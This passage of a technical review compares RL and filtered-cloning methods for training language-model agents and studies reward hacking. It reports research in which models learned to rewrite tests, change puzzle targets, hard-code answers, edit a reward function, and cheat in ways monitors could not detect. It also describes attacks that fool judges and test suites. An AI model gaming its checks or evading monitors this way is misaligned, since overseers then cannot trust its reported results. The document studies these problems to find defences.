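| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any failures. On the Qwen model, correcting for changes in the policy added 3.8 points to RAFT, while switching from RAFT++ to GRPO added only 0.2. Without clipping, correcting with probability ratios did worse than plain RAFT.

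Xiong and colleagues then added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE one at a time. Most of the improvement came from dropping problems on which all four attempts failed, which GRPO does automatically. This agrees with the noise calculation above, where scoring every failure as −1 is a poor choice for hard tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the problems on which all attempts failed or all succeeded.

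Chaudhry found a much larger gap between filtering and GRPO. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 100 counting problems, using either filtered fine-tuning or GRPO. Filtering had an advantage, because he tried nine combinations of settings for each set of problems but used one published recipe for GRPO. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO |
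|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Mixed, only those solved in some attempts | 66.9% | 77.8% |

On the easy and mixed sets, both methods had 19,200 attempts available. GRPO gained most on hard problems, solving 41–58% of the hardest third of the test set, compared with 23–30% for the filter and 29% for the untrained model. The last row shows a test of whether GRPO does better only because it skips problems where every attempt gets the same result. Removing those problems in advance didn't help the filter, so skipping them can't be the whole explanation.

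The filter in this experiment drew all its attempts from the untrained model and made several passes over them, whereas Xiong and colleagues' filter got new attempts in every iteration and had far more problems to draw on. Sampling in three rounds closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap in the last row. Learning from failures could explain the remaining 7.7 points, but GRPO also collected new attempts 300 times, used a higher learning rate and made more attempts on this set. The two studies are consistent if most of the filter's disadvantage came from old, repetitive data, but neither proves that it did.

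### LOOP and expert iteration on AppWorld

AppWorld more closely resembles the long tasks that agents perform. An agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps, for example to find out from text messages how much the user owes two friends and then pay them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 72 of these tasks, allowing up to 40 turns per attempt.

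LOOP is a form of PPO in which the agent attempts each task six times. It compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other five. It takes several training steps on each batch and clips the probability ratio of each token separately. The reward is the fraction of a task's automatic checks that the agent passes.

They also tested two methods that learn only from successes. One fine-tuned the model on 1,613 successful attempts collected from the untrained model. The other, expert iteration, collected new attempts from the current model throughout training and imitated only those that passed every check. It used the same number of attempts per task and tasks per iteration as LOOP. The challenge tasks in the table are more complex and involve apps that the agent did not see in training.

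| Training | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, one batch | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Expert iteration | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.0% | 42.7% |
| LOOP, ratios for whole trajectories | 53.3% | 27.7% |
| LOOP, ratios for turns | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| LOOP, ratios for tokens | 71.3% | 45.7% |

Both methods ignore failures, so the 10-point gain from one batch to expert iteration probably comes mostly from fresh attempts. However, a second round of collecting and fine-tuning did not significantly improve the one-batch model, so it may be important that expert iteration samples much more often.

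Expert iteration matched GRPO on normal tasks but scored 7 to 10 points lower on challenge tasks. Learning from failures could explain GRPO's advantage, but GRPO also learned from partial credit, which expert iteration discarded. Chen and colleagues found that expert iteration overfitted more to its training tasks. It was also more robust, and remained stable when trained on old attempts that often made the policy-gradient methods diverge.

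GRPO also learns from failures, so that alone cannot explain LOOP's further lead. LOOP reuses each batch for several steps and does not divide by the standard deviation. Adding that division lowered its score on normal tasks to 61.9%. LOOP's 71.3% comes from its best run. Over three runs, it averaged 66.4% on normal tasks and 41.7% on challenge tasks, so a realistic estimate of its lead over expert iteration is about 8 or 9 points rather than 13.

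Other agent experiments show that success-only training can compete. The rank-based filter in *Follow the Winners* matched PPO and GRPO on Sokoban. Adding failures through DPO made AgentEvol perform worse.

CoPE, a newer method from Yu and colleagues, combines the two kinds of training. It trains an agent with GRPO and adds a supervised loss that teaches the model, at each turn of a successful attempt, to predict the next several actions without seeing the observations in between. The loss excludes failed attempts because predicting their actions would teach the model behaviour that GRPO is meant to suppress. When the agent is in use, it still chooses one action at a time.

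Yu and colleagues tested CoPE on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop, AppWorld and a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It did better than GRPO overall but worse on the airline part of the customer-service tasks. On ScienceWorld, it needed as few as half the samples GRPO did. The extra loss added 11% to the time per training step, but the agent's attempts became shorter, so the total time per step fell by 9%. The comparison shows that GRPO leaves useful information in successful trajectories unused, but not whether an agent needs to learn from failures, since both methods do so.

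### Loss of diversity

Repeated training on small samples can also reduce the variety of an agent's solutions, and successes and failures affect that variety differently. Suppose a task has two correct solutions, A and B, and one incorrect solution, C, and the policy has a separate adjustable score for each. The table shows the policy after one gradient step of size 1 on one sampled attempt.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (incorrect) | Pass rate |
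|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After reinforcing A | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After penalising C | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Reinforcing A takes probability from B, even though B is just as good, whereas penalising C raises A and B equally. If A and B appear equally often, the effects of reinforcing each of them cancel on average. But one of them usually appears more often in any one batch, and these accidental preferences can build up over rounds.

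Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their models. RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. They suggest that the model had stopped trying different ways of reasoning. When they relaxed the clipping rule to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training. Some of the lost diversity can therefore be recovered without using failures.

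*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues, separated the effect of reinforcing correct answers from that of penalising incorrect ones. According to Chaudhry, it found that reinforcing only correct answers raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@k for large k, while penalising only incorrect answers often matched GRPO.

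Policy gradients slow this loss of diversity but do not reliably prevent it. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts (pass@64), and the models trained with GRPO solved 95.7–96.7%. This difference could be chance, but neither GRPO nor filtering raised pass@64. Both raised single-attempt accuracy, from 42.5% to 51–54% with filtering and 70–77% with GRPO. GRPO also reduced pass@k in the MaxRL experiments, so comparing each attempt with the average does not guarantee diversity.

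LOOP's agent kept much of its variety after training. In 100 attempts at one AppWorld task, it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of commands. The sequences followed four broad strategies, such as searching the user's contacts first or starting with the payment app's social feed. This result covers only one task and has no matching count for expert iteration, so it does not show that an agent trained only on successes would have been less varied.

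### Forgetting less by staying close to the model

Online reinforcement learning also seems to preserve more of a model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They used many settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely fell with GRPO, but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning on outside answers.

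The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured on the new task by KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting model. In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. In the language models, it explained 71%. Changes in the network's weights were much worse predictors.

Fresh sampling keeps the divergence small because the model learns from answers it already sometimes gives. Many policies may solve a new task equally well, and outside demonstrations can pull the model towards one far from its current policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, filtering the model's own samples gives the always-successful distribution q with the smallest KL(q‖p_old). Reward-weighted training targets this distribution, so filtered behavioural cloning on fresh samples should have the same advantage.

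Shenfeld and colleagues tested this directly on the science questions, with four methods that separate fresh data from failures.

| | Ignores failures | Learns from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the model | REINFORCE with scores of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from outside | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

REINFORCE with scores of 1 and 0, which amounts to filtered behavioural cloning on fresh samples, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. Fresh data reduced forgetting, while learning from failures had little effect on it. Song Lai and colleagues had also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to learning from failures. The four-way comparison is good evidence against that explanation, though it covers one small model and one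 kind of task.

Supervised learning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if it has the right data. In the image experiment, the network learned to label digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, and supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning.

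An agent may therefore forget more during initial cloning from another model than during later rounds of self-imitation. AgentEvol samples in only a few rounds, so its data falls between the fixed and fresh data in this experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test methods that sample from the model but keep training on old samples.

### An easier search problem

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers another explanation for why online training works well, focusing on preference data, in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers often train a reward model on these comparisons, then use it to score new answers from the language model. It is not obvious why this should work better than training the language model directly on the comparisons, because the new answers add no information about what people prefer and the reward model can only lose some of the original information.

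The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, the most important being that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions. But the routes gave different results in experiments on small language models trained to summarise text, where both routes used the DPO loss. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and training used the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

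| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |

A second pass of offline training raised the smaller model's win rate only to 52.2%, so extra training steps do not explain the gap. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward model is easier to learn from limited data, and online training then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas offline training has to search among all policies. The paper tested several other explanations and found more evidence against them than against this one, but it does not rule them out entirely.

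Both versions learned from rejected summaries, so this advantage does not come from adding failures either. Filtered behavioural cloning should share much of the benefit if it scores fresh summaries with the same simple reward model and imitates only the best ones, although the experiment did not include it.

The argument needs some adjustment for agents, because the environment usually supplies the score and there is no reward model to learn. Checking whether code passes its tests is still much easier than writing the code. But each new attempt, once tested in the environment, adds information that was not in the original data, whereas a new summary scored by an existing reward model does not. Filtered behavioural cloning uses this information when an attempt succeeds, but learns from a failed attempt only indirectly, through its absence from the successes.

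## When the reward is wrong

Reward-weighted training raises the scores of an agent's attempts, so if the scorer accepts a bad attempt, the agent learns to imitate it. For example, a coding agent's attempt that rewrites a failing test gets the same weight as one that fixes the bug if the scorer accepts both. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, and the *true reward* is the score a perfect judge would give. A *false positive* is an attempt that the scorer accepts even though it doesn't do the task, and an *exploit* is a repeatable way to produce false positives.

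### What exact filtering does to an exploit

Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 10% of its attempts, exploits the test in 2% and fails in the remaining 88%. The scorer gives 1 to honest solutions and exploits alike, so the expected reward is 0.12. The exploit's probability under the target distribution is

$$q(\text{exploit}) = \frac{1 \times 0.02}{0.12} = \frac{1}{6},$$

and honest solutions have the other five sixths. The measured pass rate rises from 12% to 100%, and the true pass rate from 10% to 83%. In the next round every attempt earns 1, so the rewards no longer vary and nothing changes. The exploit stays at one sixth of the agent's behaviour however many exact rounds follow.

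Random scoring errors disappear instead. Suppose the task has no exploit, but the scorer accepts one bad attempt in 45 by chance. These accepted bad attempts are also 2% of all attempts, so the first round gives the same result. In the second round, the scorer rejects almost all the remaining bad attempts, and their share falls to 0.4%.

An exploit becomes more common during training if it scores higher than honest solutions. For example, if one of ten tests is wrong, honest solutions might earn 0.9 while an exploit earns 1. The table shows the true pass rate in each case.

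| Exact rounds | Exploit, equal scores | Random errors | Exploit, honest solutions score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 99.6% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 100% | 63.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 100% | 37.8% |

In the last column, the average measured reward rises from 0.92 after the first round to 0.96 after the twentieth, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady progress. The same thing can happen with a binary scorer in a random environment. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time and the exploit always succeeds, the exploit becomes more common at the same rate.

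Sampling noise also moves the share. In a batch of 25 successes, the exploit's share varies around one sixth with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. If the policy fits every batch completely, the share changes randomly until it reaches 0 or 100%, and it ends at 100% in one run out of six.

Exploits make up a larger share of the successes on harder tasks. If the agent exploits the reward in 2% of its attempts, exploits account for 4% of the successes on a task that it solves honestly half the time, 67% on one that it solves 1% of the time, and all of them on one that it never solves. Weighting rules that favour hard tasks give these exploits even more weight in training. A network may also learn an exploit more easily than the honest solutions, because the same exploit can work on every task.

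In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between random errors and exploits in policy-gradient training. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and introduced errors into a correct scorer. Moderate random errors mainly delayed learning. When the scorer accepted any answer containing a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct scorer, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors. The model trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct solutions, while the one trained with "python" wrote Python-like code and made up the output.

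Exact filtering would not produce such a collapse. In a deterministic environment, it never makes an accepted attempt less likely, so the true pass rate on a task cannot fall as long as the scorer accepts all correct solutions. This guarantee does not hold in real training, which uses limited samples and shared parameters.

Models do not always learn to exploit a flawed reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs because of natural gaps in coverage. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out tests, and that false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to produce false positives.

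### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A scorer that checks only the final answer also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by guessing or invalid steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (*FAPO*, 2025) had a language model check mathematics solutions with correct final answers from three other models, and it found faulty reasoning in 20–40% of them. When they trained one of these models with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily while the faulty share stayed near 30%. The calculation above predicts a constant share when two kinds of success earn equal rewards, although this training used GRPO. More data would remove irrelevant steps that a policy picks up by chance, but not these faults, because the scorer keeps rewarding them.

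Ding and colleagues give sound solutions a reward of 1, faulty ones 0 and wrong answers −1. For reward-weighted training, a developer could add 1 to each score, giving weights of 2, 1 and 0. Each exact round would then halve the odds of a faulty solution against a sound one, so a faulty share of 30% would fall to 5% after three rounds. If the model had only faulty solutions to a problem, they would still receive all the weight, which may be useful early on. When Ding and colleagues treated faulty solutions as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but did better later.

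Some rewarded solutions are also correct partly by luck. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) kept the first 90% of the reasoning in correct solutions and had the models regenerate the rest. For short solutions to hard problems, the new version was correct only 74% of the time on average.

### Countdown-Code

Measuring exploits requires knowing the true reward, which is usually hard to determine. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate it exactly. The model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of several given numbers once, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It gets one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns edited versions of both.

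The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore cheat by rewriting the test so it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is an exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes wrote, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a solution. They fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered set, which is filtered behavioural cloning with a flawed filter. They then trained these models with GRPO on the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward.

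After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the exploit returned within about 100 steps, and cheating peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither model learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning without being fine-tuned first.

The form of the cheating also suggests that it came from the contaminated data. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model almost always cheated by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits before fine-tuning the 7B model and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any remedy they tried.

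Some models cheated less than others. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and Llama-3.2-3B did so less than 20% of the time. But when exploits made up 5% or more of a smaller dataset of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time, so how often it cheated depended on the amount of contamination.

The cheating also spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, a language-model judge classified 38% of the trained Qwen2.5-7B model's passing solutions as cheating, up from 3% before any training. The flagged solutions typically hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, a different trick from the one in the training data.

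The amplification in these experiments came from GRPO, so they don't show what repeated filtered cloning would do. Countdown-Code is also a single-turn task in which the model can edit its own test, and many real systems prevent such edits. *Honesty to Subterfuge* offers more direct evidence about repeated filtered cloning. It used expert iteration to train GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts, which the model had produced by repeatedly reflecting on earlier ones. This training could teach the model to game its tasks, and in very rare cases the model edited its own reward function.

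### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Removing every exploit from the data may not be enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) generated solutions with an instruction that encouraged cheating, removed the solutions that cheated, and trained on the rest without the instruction.

The tasks were coding problems in which one visible test was wrong, so passing every test required a special case for the wrong one. The experimenters instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to add the special case, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a language-model judge to filter out the remaining exploits, and inspected the data by hand. The final set had 146 examples.

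After training on these honest solutions, GPT-4o-mini cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. Cheating decreased when the training data kept the original instruction.

A likely explanation is that the loss covers thoughts as well as actions:

$$\log \pi(h,a) = \log \pi(h) + \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

Filtering by outcome selects honest actions, but training on the filtered data also makes the reasoning that accompanied those actions more likely. Half of that reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a special case but wrote the correct function.

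Suppose that before training, a model thinks about the tests in 5% of its attempts. It cheats in 40% of those attempts and 1% of the others, or 3% overall. Training on honest solutions might reduce the 40% to 20% but make the model think about the tests in 50% of its attempts, and it would then cheat in 10.5% overall. If the model had thought about the tests in 80% of its attempts before training, ending at the same rates would mean a drop in cheating from 32% to 10.5%.

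The results for other models fit this pattern. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

The evidence comes from a small dataset and one kind of task, plus a multiple-choice version of it. The experiment did not test the explanation directly by training on the answers without the reasoning. An ordinary reward-weighted loop uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and doing so reduced cheating in this experiment. The risk is greater when developers give a demonstrator hints and delete those hints from the training data. The experimenters think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat.

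### Better verifiers

The most obvious remedy is a more accurate scorer, but a scorer without exploits can be hard to build. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that got a known-wrong patch to pass the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Adding tests can create new errors. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

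Language-model judges can wrongly approve, for example, empty answers or stock opening phrases. In one study in the survey, fine-tuning a judge on known tricks reduced the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. But a new search found phrases that still fooled the improved judges 9–31% of the time.

A better verifier blocks known exploits but may miss new ones. If it checks only outcomes, it also accepts correct answers reached through faulty steps. Evidence on agents is especially limited, as the survey found no studies of how scoring errors affect training on long agent tasks.

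### Filtering outcomes and reasoning

A practical advantage of reward-weighted training is that the successful attempts form a fixed dataset between rounds, so a developer can inspect them before the model learns from them. The clean filter in Countdown-Code worked this way, but it relied on an exact check of the true reward. Where cheating requires editing a protected file, comparing the file before and after the attempt is enough to detect it.

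An imperfect detector can still work if it misses exploits at random. In the first example, if a detector catches half of all exploits, they make up 9% of attempts after one round instead of 17%, and the odds of an exploit then halve in each further round. Suppose instead that the agent has two exploits, each used in 1% of attempts, and the detector catches only one of them. The other also reaches 9% after one round, but it stays there.

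*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found this kind of blind spot in a small language model trained in six environments with monitors that could detect only some exploits. Whether the detected exploits were filtered out or penalised, the model still cheated, almost exclusively in ways the monitors could not detect.

Reducing an exploit's reward without setting it to zero can still make cheating less likely. If an exploit earns 0.25 and an honest solution earns 1, the odds of cheating fall by a factor of four per exact round. On a task that the agent never solves honestly, however, normalisation cancels the reduction, as it does with small bonuses.

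Filtering on the reasoning can catch bad attempts whose outcomes look fine. The simplest way is to have a language model read the reasoning, but an agent can use a leaked answer and still write a plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cut the agent's reasoning short at several points and make it answer immediately. If its early answers earn the reward, it probably took a shortcut. This worked better than a language-model monitor, but it only works when the agent writes out its reasoning and the exploit is easier than the task. One small model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, which defeated both methods.

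In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how training on each piece of reasoning would change a small set of the model's parameters. They sort the resulting vectors into two clusters and inspect 16 examples from each to decide which one contains the exploits. On coding problems with leaked solutions, the method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 80%, compared with 60% for cutting the reasoning short and 10% for a monitor. Using it to select examples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning reduced cheating and improved true performance. The method becomes less accurate once more than 90% of the attempts are exploits, so a developer has to use it early.

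Reasoning filters can also reject good data. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical when they check solutions, flagging trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

### Smaller steps

A limit on how far each round moves the policy slows exploits and honest solutions equally. If the agent in the first example moves only halfway to the target, it solves the task honestly 47% of the time and cheats 9% of the time, still a ratio of five to one. Measuring how far the policy has moved does not reveal cheating either. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models with and without loopholes, the KL divergence from the starting model rose similarly in both cases.

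Smaller steps prevent a rare exploit from taking over at once. Suppose an agent can pass a task only through an exploit that appears in 0.1% of its attempts. One exact update raises this to 100%. Adding 0.1 to every reward keeps the policy closer to its old behaviour, so the exploit appears in 1% of attempts after the first round, 11% after the second and 57% after the third. This gives the developer two more rounds to notice the exploit and fix the scorer, but it also slows legitimate improvement on other tasks.
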